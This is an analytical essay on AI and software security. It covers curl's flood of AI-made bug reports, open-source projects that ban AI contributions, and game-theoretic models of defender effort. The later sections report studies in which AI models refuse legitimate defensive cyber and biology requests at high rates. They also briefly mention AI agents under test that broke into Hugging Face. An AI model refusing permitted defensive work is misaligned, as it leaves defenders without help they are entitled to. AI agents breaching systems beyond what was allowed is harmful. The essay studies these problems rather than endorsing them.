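Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped a little. He suspected that people were sending junk in the hope of getting the $500 to $10,000 that curl offered for a genuine flaw until the end of January 2026. Yet in the same talk he said that AI tools had found more than 100 bugs in curl that every other method had missed. The maintainers benefited from using AI themselves, even though strangers' careless use of it was wasting their time.

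Ending the rewards brought only temporary relief. In his weekly email *Daniel's week* of 12 February, Stenberg (2026) wrote that fewer reports were arriving, although some were still junk. By 11 April he was receiving them at a little over twice the 2025 rate. Their quality was now high, but many described bugs that did not affect security, and he had confirmed only one of that week's seven as a vulnerability. In June he counted more than one report a day and 13 vulnerabilities awaiting the next release, a record for curl. A week later, 18 vulnerabilities were waiting. He also reported that an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits had just spent a week on curl's code in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues, one of which was a confirmed vulnerability.

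Good reports were a burden too. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) called them "easy to generate, hard to process". Each one takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer, although the repair itself is usually quick. He quoted an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells rival security software and chose the example. Even at five minutes per finding, though, the review would cost far more than the scan, so staff time matters most when comparing AI with its alternatives.

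In July curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, whether or not AI had helped to write them. They did this because they were exhausted, not on principle, but the pause is the nearest thing to an experiment in refusing reports. Stenberg (2026) called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected, and no company bought a support contract to stay covered. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but said it would surprise him. This is weak evidence of safety, since victims can take months to notice a careful attack. In October curl published a release a few weeks early to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them in its second-highest severity category, which it had used only twice since 2021. A report of that flaw in July would have had to wait until August.

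On 26 October the curl project began handling less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help (Stenberg, 2026). Around then it also joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects. The first scan reported 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the weakness it warned about. He thought somebody else would probably have found and reported these flaws anyway, and that curl might reconsider taking part if later findings were as trivial.

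AI as a whole seems to have helped curl's defenders a lot, though one more outside scan now adds little. When one such scan was run, the project had already confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. It had fixed 215 in the nearly 30 years up to its release in early September. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, does not say how many of the 81 were found by AI, but he wrote in April that most reports were made with its help. By November, so many people were scanning curl with AI models that each new scan mostly repeated others' findings or turned up minor issues they had left.

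### The case that defenders need something else

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that the alternatives to AI are better than its vendors suggest. He rejects their claims that AI has let attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003 another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds. An LLM is slow by comparison. Hutchins has studied criminals' systems from the inside for over a decade, and he believes most criminals don't yet use generative AI because they can buy good tools made without it. He argues that the defences that stop even the fastest attacks are old and need no AI.

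The history of worms supports Hutchins. Microsoft had patched the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the attack, and the flaw behind Slammer six months before. Most victims needed to install an existing patch. But somebody had to find those flaws before Microsoft could patch them. Hutchins is arguing about how to protect a network, which is a different job from Mozilla's. A hospital can gain little from an AI product that watches its network but a great deal from AI that finds flaws in the software it runs.

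Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives a reason to expect AI to help attackers more than defenders. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the agency, starts from the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Attackers can tell when an attack has worked, and automated tools are well suited to tasks with such a clear signal. The rest of Chismon's argument, as summarised in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), is that defenders often get no such signal and that they act on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the same disruption as an attack. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Heaton's *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (2026) repeats some of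 the agency's examples of what holds defenders back, such as getting money to replace an old server or finding a time when staff can install patches, neither of which an AI product solves.

This argument is convincing about running an organisation's network but much less so about searching source code. A maintainer who tests a suspected flaw gets nearly as clear a result as an attacker, because both can see whether the program misbehaves. The maintainer can also test a copy, so a mistake harms nobody. Chismon still suggests using AI, starting with low-risk tasks such as summarising threat intelligence. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks. Until such systems are reliable, Chismon wants organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means.

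When Chismon wrote in September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. By December the NCSC sounded more worried. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in leading models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. That warning is in tension with Hutchins's view that AI continues a decades-old trend.

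However, stronger attackers make every good defence more valuable, including those that need no AI, so they do not by themselves prove premise 2. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post from November, concerns attacks by AI agents, and if the weaknesses are familiar, many of the remedies should be too. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience. The December warning strengthens premise 2 mainly where speed decides the outcome. A manual review that would find a flaw within a year is a reasonable alternative to AI if attackers need two years to find it, but a poor one if they need a month.

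### Finding, fixing and installing

Users are safe from a flaw only after someone has found it, someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix. The slowest stage limits the process. Suppose AI raises the number of serious flaws a project finds each month from four to 40, but its maintainers have time to fix only ten. Then AI adds six fixes a month, not 36. If they had time to fix only four, AI would add none. It might let them choose the worst four of the 40, but assessing the reports would also take time.

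Bug fixing already lags well behind bug finding. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) describes Patch the Planet as part of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Trail of Bits, which publishes results from Patch the Planet, reports that projects had accepted fixes for 466 of 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases, and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision. The remaining two-thirds had no accepted or pending fix, though projects had closed some of those reports after checking them. AI may help with fixing as well. In February Stenberg said that patches written by AI were never good. By November a few of OSS-Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but a person still had to work through the report and write the fix in most cases.

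A fix can also sit in a project's current code without being in the version people use. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research into such gaps, which used to be very hard to find and are now very easy. Attackers can look for them too, and can locate the flaw by reading the fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so projects must patch and release faster. A flaw that has been fixed in the current code but not in a release can temporarily be more dangerous than one nobody has found.

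AI helps least with installing updates. A large American power company once asked curl's developers to update a copy of curl that its scanner had flagged on a Windows machine. Stenberg explained that they couldn't, because thousands of Windows programs include their own copies of curl's code, and only whoever built that copy could safely replace it. The company had to work out which program had put it there and get an update from that program's maker.

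Refusing AI therefore does most harm at the finding stage, to defenders who have the staff to fix what a model finds and can deliver the fixes quickly. If Mozilla had refused, most of those 271 flaws would have stayed in Firefox for attackers with a similar model to find. An overworked volunteer project loses much less by turning away one more unchecked scan, but more by rejecting a checked report with a workable fix, as a strict ban on AI-made reports might require. An organisation that only runs other people's software loses least by not using AI, provided it installs their patches promptly.

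## How individual refusals add up

A maintainer who rejects an AI-generated report does users no harm if somebody else finds and fixes the same flaw in time. Premise 3 is that nobody does, so the replaceability *r* in the net-loss formula is near zero. But *r* depends less on the person who abstains than on how individual efforts combine and whether others do more when one person does less.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which efforts can combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer security and used the walls of a city as an illustration. If the city has one wall and its overall strength decides whether the city survives, protection depends on the sum of the builders' efforts. If the enemy can climb over at the lowest point, only the lowest stretch matters. If there are several walls and the enemy has to get over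 all of them, only the highest matters. With *x*ᵢ for the effort of defender *i* and *F* for the resulting protection, the formulas are:

- Total effort: *F* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest link: *F* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)
- Best shot: *F* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

### Who steps in when somebody refuses

Varian's defenders are self-interested. Defender *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the system holds and pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of effort. The probability *P*(*F*) that the system holds rises with protection, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. The defender therefore chooses the effort that maximises

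*P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

and wants no more protection once *v*ᵢ*P*′(*F*) = *c*ᵢ, the point at which another unit would cost exactly what it gained. Defenders with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ, want more protection.

When protection depends on the sum of all defenders' efforts (total effort), each defender only tops up what the others provide, so the one with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work and the rest free-ride. Varian finds the same when protection depends on the greatest single effort (best shot). When it depends on the smallest effort (weakest link), nobody gains by doing more than the least active defender, so they all match one another, and protection can be no higher than the defender with the lowest ratio wants.

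Suppose a bank, a university and a volunteer depend on the same program. The bank wants it to get ten hours of AI review a week, the university seven and the volunteer four. Under total effort, the bank does all ten hours. A refusal by the university or the volunteer changes nothing, because neither was doing any review. If the bank refuses, the university does seven hours, so the program loses three hours and *r* is 0.7.

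In the weakest-link case, all three work four hours each, perhaps on separate parts of the program. If any of them refuses, the other two stop too, since their hours would be wasted. So a refusal can remove more work than the abstainer's own contribution, a possibility premise 3 leaves out.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, start from the observation that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. In their experiments, in which people contributed one after another, free riding was lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot. This is a problem for anyone who expects others to step in, because people are most inclined to leave the job to somebody else under best shot, where one person can completely replace another.

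Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that adding backups can make a system less reliable. Two people assigned to check something that either could check alone, for example, might each relax because of the other. Something similar may have happened with Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The flawed version came out in March 2012, and anyone could read the code, but nobody reported the flaw for two years. Then researchers at Google and at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it separately, within weeks of each other.

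Varian's weakest-link result also points to a problem for open-source software. An unpaid maintainer does the work of checking reports, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. That maintainer could easily have the lowest ratio of benefit to cost in the whole system, and so set the level of protection for companies that would gladly pay for more. Varian's remedy is for a court to set a standard of care and make anyone who falls below it pay for the failure. That would be a strange way to treat volunteers, who could simply stop. CNCF suggests reducing their burden instead. Companies could pay for scanning and for professional help with sorting reports, or free their own experts to work on the projects they use. This would do nothing for maintainers who object to AI on principle, but it would help those who refuse because they are exhausted, who are the larger group if Schwartz is right.

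### The same refusal in different systems

The three examples here use invented numbers and hold everyone else's behaviour fixed to isolate the effect of one refusal. In the first, a system has ten software components and falls if attackers breach any one of them. They have a 2% chance of breaching each component if its defenders use AI and a 10% chance if not. In the second, there is one flaw that any of ten defenders can find. Each has a 50% chance of finding it with AI and a 20% chance without. In the third, ten teams work through a long list of flaws, and each team repairs ten a month with AI and seven without.

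| | All ten use AI | One refuses | All ten refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers breach at least one of ten components | 18.3% | 25.0% | 65.1% |
| Chance that all ten defenders miss the flaw | 0.10% | 0.16% | 10.7% |
| Flaws repaired in a month | 100 | 97 | 70 |

The first row comes from multiplying the chances that each component holds. If all ten defenders use AI, the system survives with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. If one refuses, the probability is 0.98⁹ × 0.9, or 75.0%. The second row comes from multiplying the chances that each defender misses the flaw. The product is 0.5¹⁰ if all use AI and 0.5⁹ × 0.8 if one refuses.

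The same refusal adds nearly seven percentage points of risk in the first system and about 0.06 points in the second. In the first, it makes one component eight points easier to breach, which matters when the other nine hold, as they do 83% of the time. In the second, it lowers one defender's chance of finding the flaw by 30 points, but this matters only when the other nine all miss it, which happens one time in 512. So *r* is about 99.8% for the flaw. It is zero for the components, because protecting one component doesn't make up for a weakness in another.

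The harm a refusal does also depends on how many defenders have already refused. Once nine have refused to look for the flaw with AI, a refusal by the tenth raises the chance of missing it from 6.7% to 10.7%, an increase about 70 times as large as the first refusal caused. Each of the first few to refuse can truthfully say that their choice made almost no difference, but if everyone reasons that way, the flaw is over 100 times as likely to survive as if no one had refused. With the components, the first refusal does more harm than the last, because the system is more likely to fall anyway once the others are weak.

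The ten components are not quite a weakest link in the strict sense, because protecting the other nine still helps. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the 1983 paper, gave a formula for cases between weakest link and total effort:

*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

*X* is the total protection, *x*₁ is the smallest contribution, *x*₂ the next smallest and so on, and the weights *w* get smaller as the contributions get larger. The formula gives total effort if every weight is one, and the weakest link if the first weight is one and the rest are zero.

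The strict case applies again when attackers can inspect all ten components but have time to attack only one. They choose the easiest, so the risk is 2% if every component's defenders use AI and 10% if even one group refuses. It stays at 10% no matter how many more groups refuse.

The components could also belong to ten separate hospitals that share nothing. Grossklags (2008) applied the three arrangements to security and added a fourth, the weakest target, where attackers hit only the least protected party. A hospital that refuses AI then draws the attack, and its neighbours may be safer as a result. The refusing hospital's patients are worse off, even if the total number of attacks stays the same.

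### When everyone uses the same model

These calculations assume that the defenders succeed or fail independently, which may not be true if they all use the same model. In the extreme case, the model finds the flaw for every defender or for none of them, so the chance that all ten miss it is 50%, not 0.10%. Nine of the scans then add nothing, so replacing one of them with an abstainer's search by hand cuts the chance of missing the flaw from 50% to 40%. If all ten search by hand, the chance falls to 10.7%.

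The gain comes from looking for the flaw in different ways, which defenders can do without refusing AI. Using the model and also searching by hand would leave a 5.4% chance of missing the flaw. Switching to a different model with independent blind spots would cut the chance from 50% to 25%, which is also lower than the abstainer's.

Shared blind spots have the opposite effect on the ten components. If the same model protects all of them and fails on all of them together, attackers breach at least one only 2% of the time. One refusal raises that to 11.8%, an increase of almost ten percentage points, compared with under seven when the failures were independent. But when the shared model fails, attackers breach every component it protects at once, which would be much worse if the components belonged to ten different organisations.

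Different models find many of the same flaws, but not all, as curl's repeated scans suggest. Attackers can also use the same models as defenders. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to the oss-security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) points out that when one person finds a flaw with a tool, someone else may find it with the same tool. That person may send the project a duplicate report or use the flaw in an attack. Bachmeyer thinks duplicate reports may be a sign that a flaw is already partly public and that maintainers should hurry.

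Refusal weakens defenders more than a count of repaired flaws would suggest. Suppose a program has ten flaws and a popular model can find six of them. A maintainer who scans with that model can repair all six flaws that attackers using it would find. If the maintainer instead finds six of the ten by hand, at random, the number of repairs is the same, but on average 2.4 of the flaws those attackers would find remain.

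### Software projects that refuse AI

On 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No, an online catalogue, listed 22 open-source projects that ban AI-generated contributions. It relies on suggestions from the public and an automated check of each project's policy, so it probably misses many. Some of the 22 are games and one is a programming course, and a missed flaw in these would probably harm few people. Others, such as the image library libvips and the PDF tool pdfcpu, handle files that may come from strangers. The most popular, Immich, stores people's photographs and videos.

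Not all of these bans are principled. The maintainers of one project, a list of add-ons for Anthropic's Claude, stopped taking AI-assisted submissions because they were getting too many. Meilisearch, a search engine that advertises its own AI features, applies its ban on AI-generated material only to outside contributors. Four of the better-known projects show how much the bans differ.

QEMU lets one computer imitate another, and many companies use it to run virtual machines. A flaw in it could let an attacker break out of a virtual machine and into the computer that hosts it. QEMU's *Code provenance* says the project declines contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". Contributors must certify that they have the legal right to submit their code, and QEMU's developers don't see how anyone can do that while the copyright status of AI output is unsettled. But the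 policy explicitly allows people to use AI for research, debugging and static analysis (examining code without running it), as long as they don't include the output in their contributions.

A researcher can therefore use a model to find a vulnerability in QEMU and write the fix by hand. This takes longer than letting the model write it, though many fixes are short. In *docs/devel*, Bonzini (2026), a QEMU developer, proposed in May that the project allow AI-written bug fixes of up to 20 lines, along with tests, documentation and mechanical changes. He argued that projects that accept AI-assisted code had so far avoided serious legal trouble, and that small changes are easy to remove if a problem turns up.

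Bonzini would also have let individual maintainers approve larger contributions. Another developer, Peter Maydell, objected that this would address concerns about reviewers' workload but not about copyright, because a contribution with copyright problems would affect the whole project. He was also unenthusiastic about AI-written documentation, which nobody can test by running it. The catalogue still listed the ban as of its last check in October.

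The Servo project, which develops an engine for displaying web pages, bans "content generated by large language models or other probabilistic tools" in code, issues and comments. According to its rules, quoted by Willison (2025), such tools make it easy to produce plausible code that the contributor neither understands nor has tested, which wastes reviewers' limited time. The project also cites security, because a browser engine has to cope with hostile web pages and code that seems to work may still be unsafe. It has ethical objections too, including to the use of AI to undermine workers and justify layoffs, and does not want to perpetuate such harms "even if only indirectly".

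Servo's security argument is about the code a project accepts. If AI-written code would have introduced five serious flaws that reviewers missed, keeping it out protects users from all five, and this counts towards *g* in the net-loss formula. The argument is not a reason to refuse a correct report about an existing flaw.

The programming language Zig has a policy that includes the line "No LLMs for issues" and bars contributors from using a model even to translate their comments. *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026), written from inside the foundation that runs the project, explains why. Helping a newcomer with a first contribution often takes more work than writing the code oneself. Zig's developers do it anyway, as a bet that the newcomer will become a trusted and productive colleague. Cro compares this to poker, where players judge the person rather than the cards.

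By this reasoning, even a perfect AI-written contribution is a poor bet if the person behind it learns nothing. Most of those Zig received were far from perfect. Some did not compile, and some first-time contributors submitted 10,000 lines at once. Other people denied using a model, then repeated its mistakes when reviewers asked questions. Cro thinks AI can do better than this, but that Zig has plenty of other contributors to choose from.

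Cro's argument would still hold under the perfect-tool test, but it is about how to run a project rather than about right and wrong. If projects are short of people who can repair flaws, one that trains more of them may be more secure in five years than one that accepted every usable patch. It is uncertain whether Zig's ban has that effect, and the argument applies much less well to vulnerability reports than to code, because a report of a dangerous flaw helps the project even if the person who sent it never contributes again.

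The strictest of the four is stb, a collection of small libraries that programmers can copy into their own software. The best known, stb_image, reads image files. The project rejects AI-generated code and documentation, and "code or bug reports which has been reviewed or analyzed by AI". stb's *AI AND LLM ARE FORBIDDEN* appears to contain an earlier version of the rules, which told people to write issues themselves but did not mention AI analysis.

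The ban comes from a project whose maintainer cares about security. That version ranks security problems in stb_image second in priority, behind crashes, and says the maintainer generally turns down new image formats because each would give attackers more to target. It gives no reason for the AI ban.

### Code, reports and the maintainer's veto

A ban on AI-written code need not weaken a project's defence, because people can still use AI to find flaws and then repair them by hand. A ban on reports of flaws found with AI can weaken it, because only the maintainers can put a repair into the official version. Searching public code for flaws is close to best shot, since one good searcher is enough. If a maintainer declines to scan a popular program with AI, others will probably scan it anyway, so *r* may be high. But if the maintainers refuse to read the reports, those searches don't help get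 the official version repaired, however many people find the flaw.

This is why someone who is easy to replace as a searcher can be nearly impossible to replace as a gatekeeper. Many programs may also depend on the same library, so that person's refusal can make the library the weak component in systems whose other developers use AI.

At least nine of the 22 projects in the catalogue extend their bans to issues, but this count overstates how many refuse AI-assisted security reports. Some ban only AI-written text, so a person who finds a flaw with AI, checks it and describes it in their own words may be within the rules. Many projects also take vulnerability reports through a separate private channel, which a ban on AI-written issues may not cover. The stb project is stricter and tells people not to use AI "in any way, shape, or form" when submitting.

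Other projects take a middle course. NLnet Labs, a Dutch maker of software for the internet's address system, accepts reports of vulnerabilities found with LLMs under its *LLM POLICY*. A human must verify the flaw and its severity and disclose the model's help, and may attach the model's suggested fix to help locate the problem. GeoServer, which publishes maps and other geographic data, also lets people use AI to find vulnerabilities and write them up. Either rule would keep out much of the junk that swamped curl, as long as reporters followed it.

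Another weakness of a total ban is that maintainers can't tell how someone found a flaw. People who hide that they used AI, as curl's reporters soon did, can get their reports read, while those who follow the rules either stay silent or say they used it and get turned away. So a strict ban may stop more of the careful reporters than of the careless ones.

None of this shows that attackers have harmed anyone because of a ban. Open Source Says No records each policy, its scope and the date of the last check, but it has no figures on breaches or repair times. Comparing the number of known vulnerabilities would be misleading, because a project that turns away reports will tend to have fewer known flaws whether or not it is safer. A fairer test would be to run the same model over similar projects with and without bans, confirm the results by hand, count the serious flaws that remain, and measure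 how many of them each project repairs within, say, three months.

### What to do with a report that nobody will accept

Someone who uses AI to find a serious flaw in a project like stb has three obvious choices. They can publish it, keep quiet about it, or fix it in a separate copy of the program, known as a fork.

Responsible disclosure normally includes an embargo, which keeps a flaw secret until the maintainers have fixed it. On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley wrote on the oss-security list that he was "sorely tempted" to drop embargoes for anything a researcher had found with an LLM, because he would assume others could find it just as easily. In May, Alan Coopersmith replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs for the internet's address system seemed to agree. A company selling AI security tools called the idea absurd, arguing that private reports let projects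 work at their own pace and public ones help attackers. Bachmeyer answered that secrecy takes work and can delay the fix, so an embargo is worthwhile only if it keeps attackers from learning of the flaw.

That argument was about projects in general, but an embargo makes even less sense when the maintainers have refused to look. Its purpose is to give them time to fix the flaw, and they are not using it. Keeping quiet is also risky. If attackers with the same model have a 10% chance of finding the flaw each month, they have a 72% chance of finding it within a year.

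Publishing at least lets other people act. Linux distributors can repair the copy they package, companies can stop using the program, and the maintainers may decide to fix a flaw that everyone can now see. But it also reveals the flaw to attackers who would not have found it themselves. How well publishing works depends on who can respond without the maintainers' help. When most people get a program from a few distributors, warning those distributors privately and then publishing could work well. This would work badly for stb_image, because nobody has a list of all the programs that contain a copy.

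A reporter can sometimes avoid the dilemma by reproducing the flaw without AI and writing the report by hand. This may satisfy projects that object only to generated text, but it takes time and contradicts advice meant to help maintainers. CNCF tells people to have AI write and test a working attack as proof and draft a fix, with a human reviewing everything before it is sent. A report that followed this advice could break the rules at Zig and Servo, and would certainly break stb's.

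The remaining choice is to fork the project, which means maintaining a separate copy of it. Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025, is written in Zig, and its developers maintain their own fork of the language. Willison (2026) reports that they made their fork compile Bun four times as fast and did not plan to offer the change to Zig because of its ban on AI-assisted contributions. One of Zig's core contributors said the project would not have accepted that patch anyway, for reasons unrelated to AI.

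Although the change only made the compiler faster, a security repair could stay in a fork in the same way. A fork's developers have to keep merging the original project's changes into it. Bun has a wealthy owner to pay for that work, but it is a lot to ask of someone who only wanted to report a bug. Even a well-kept fork helps only the people who use it. If it repairs every flaw that the original leaves open and 30% of users move to it, *r* is 0.3 for the users as a whole but zero for each user who stays with the original.

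## When suppliers build the refusal into the tool

A refusal that a supplier builds into an AI model affects everyone who relies on that model for defence, whether or not they agree with the supplier's reasons. A maintainer who bans AI-made reports, by contrast, decides how to defend only one project.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models refused to help with critical parts of the response, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it hosted itself. Few companies know more about running such models, and a hospital in the same position would probably have had to respond to the attack without AI help.

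Suppliers have a reason to refuse that maintainers lack, because their refusals can also keep help from attackers. When they do, *a* in the net-loss formula may be large.

### The student defence competition

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for training them, tried to measure how often models refuse requests from defenders. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 6.6%. The overall rate was 12.2%.

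The refusal rate varied a lot by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure) and 34.3% about analysing malware. They refused 22.7% of requests about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% about responding to incidents, and none about reading logs.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained any of 11 words common in attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The study's headline figure, that security terms make refusal 2.72 times as likely, comes from this comparison. But the requests with these words may also have asked for riskier things, because Campbell and colleagues sorted the students' own requests by vocabulary rather than writing matched pairs. They nevertheless describe the other requests as equivalent in meaning.

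The models refused requests more often when students said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned, for example, the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Students may have been more likely to explain themselves when a request looked suspicious, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the models refused 13.7% of requests for the same tasks without such statements. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat claims of authority as suspicious because attackers make them too.

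The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones overall, not just those that contained forbidden words. A classifier given only whether a request contained those words or claimed authorisation could barely predict refusals, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827. Defenders whose job is to study attacks will find it hard to avoid making requests that resemble harmful ones.

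This evidence comes from one competition and from models that developers have since replaced. The software that counted refusals looked for typical phrases, and it overcounted. In a check of 200 responses, it found refusals in 50%, while human raters found them in 35%. Some refusals were also not clearly mistakes. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and a supplier has some reason to refuse that to a stranger.

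The larger gap is that the study counted refusals but did not measure the damage they caused. Campbell and colleagues describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but give no result. A student whose request is refused can do the job by hand or ask a teammate, and may lose only a minute. The researchers worry more about autonomous agents, which might fail at a step without alerting anyone and leave a system exposed.

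### Refusals by newer models

Current models refuse some kinds of defensive work more often than the 2024 models did, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Saebo and colleagues gave ten models three jobs for each of 430 vulnerable programs: find and explain a flaw, demonstrate that it was real, and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Security experts rated each demonstration by how much work it would leave for an attacker. The researchers counted explanations and low-rated demonstrations as safe, and everything else as risky.

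Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The other two helped with some risky requests and were poor at telling risky demonstrations from harmless ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. On the tasks whose results the researchers could check, these models succeeded at 62–68% of the safe ones and 59–64% of the risky ones, the highest rates for both kinds of task.

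*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, September 2026) found far fewer refusals. The study put questions from a public security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models answered nearly all of the 50 plainly benign questions and gave full answers to 75.3% of the 50 ambiguous ones. The two studies are compatible if models now answer most forum questions but refuse hands-on work, such as searching a vulnerable program for its flaw. Maintainers need help with that search most.

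Practitioners' accounts are closer to the first study. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Varin Khera of the security firm SECStrike.ai told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had reported about 5% false positives for Claude Fable 5, but that his firm's tests found significantly more. Routine terms such as CVE, the standard label for a publicly known flaw, often caused the system to pass a request to an older model. Luta Security, a consultancy that has criticised these safeguards, quotes Anthropic's admission that they flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Neither firm is neutral, and a false-positive rate depends heavily on which requests are counted, so a rate that is low for programmers in general could still be high for people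 who work on security all day.

The same problem occurs in biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of benign biological research requests, while models from Mistral and Amazon refused almost nothing, benign or not. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on a defensive task, screening 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 94 sequences, 37 of them harmless, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89, 18 of them harmless. Refusing the toxin stand-ins was also a failure, because the models were supposed to flag them. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

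### What suppliers get for refusing

Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models "block most cyber work". The blocking is meant to limit what malicious users can do, and Anthropic says it is trying to reduce false positives for secure coding.

The suppliers' best argument is that a refusal may stop a beginner, even though a capable intruder can find another way to work, and that there are many more beginners. Saebo and colleagues note Anthropic's report that engineers with no security background obtained working exploits overnight with Claude Mythos Preview. That is a very large increase in what an unskilled person can do, and it widens Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

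*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to discount this argument. A small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, and the risk often lies with a few capable groups that can find, adapt or build their own tools. If so, turning away a thousand beginners may prevent less damage than turning away one such group. But this pattern comes mostly from a time when beginners had only basic tools. If a model can do the expert's part of the work for them, the number of beginners matters much more than it used to.

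Defenders and attackers can both go elsewhere when a model refuses, and a rough formula shows why this matters:

net protection from refusing = *N*ₐ*h*(1 − *s*ₐ) − *N*ᵈ*b*(1 − *s*ᵈ).

Here *N*ₐ is the number of attackers who would ask for help, *h* is the harm each would do with it, and *s*ₐ is the share who would get equally good help elsewhere. *N*ᵈ is the number of defenders, *b* is the damage each would prevent, and *s*ᵈ is the share who would get the help elsewhere.

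Suppose 20 attackers would each use a tool to do $100,000 of damage, and 1,000 defenders would each use it to prevent $1,000 of damage. If nobody has an alternative, refusing everyone prevents $2 million of damage and costs defenders $1 million, so it is worthwhile. If 80% of the attackers but only 40% of the defenders switch to an open-weight model, refusing prevents $400,000 and costs $600,000, so it is not worthwhile. If 80% of both groups switch, refusing prevents $400,000 and costs $200,000, so it is worthwhile again.

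These invented numbers show that an open alternative doesn't make refusal pointless by itself, but does when attackers switch to it more readily than defenders. Campbell and colleagues think they do, because an attacker can pick any model while a defender has to use what an employer allows. Hugging Face's response shows that some defenders can switch quickly, though nobody seems to have measured how many do. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by some months, so at first neither side gets quite as much help after switching. But on the known flaws that Saebo and colleagues used, a defender would have done better with an open-weight model than with a closed one that kept refusing.

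### Judging a request by what it would do

A supplier can hinder defenders less by getting better at choosing which requests to refuse. Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, propose judging each request by its technical content and ignoring what users say about their purpose, because attackers can lie. They found that when given two requests for identical actions, three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

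Their framework has five measures:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the answer supplies
- how much the answer could improve somebody's defences
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

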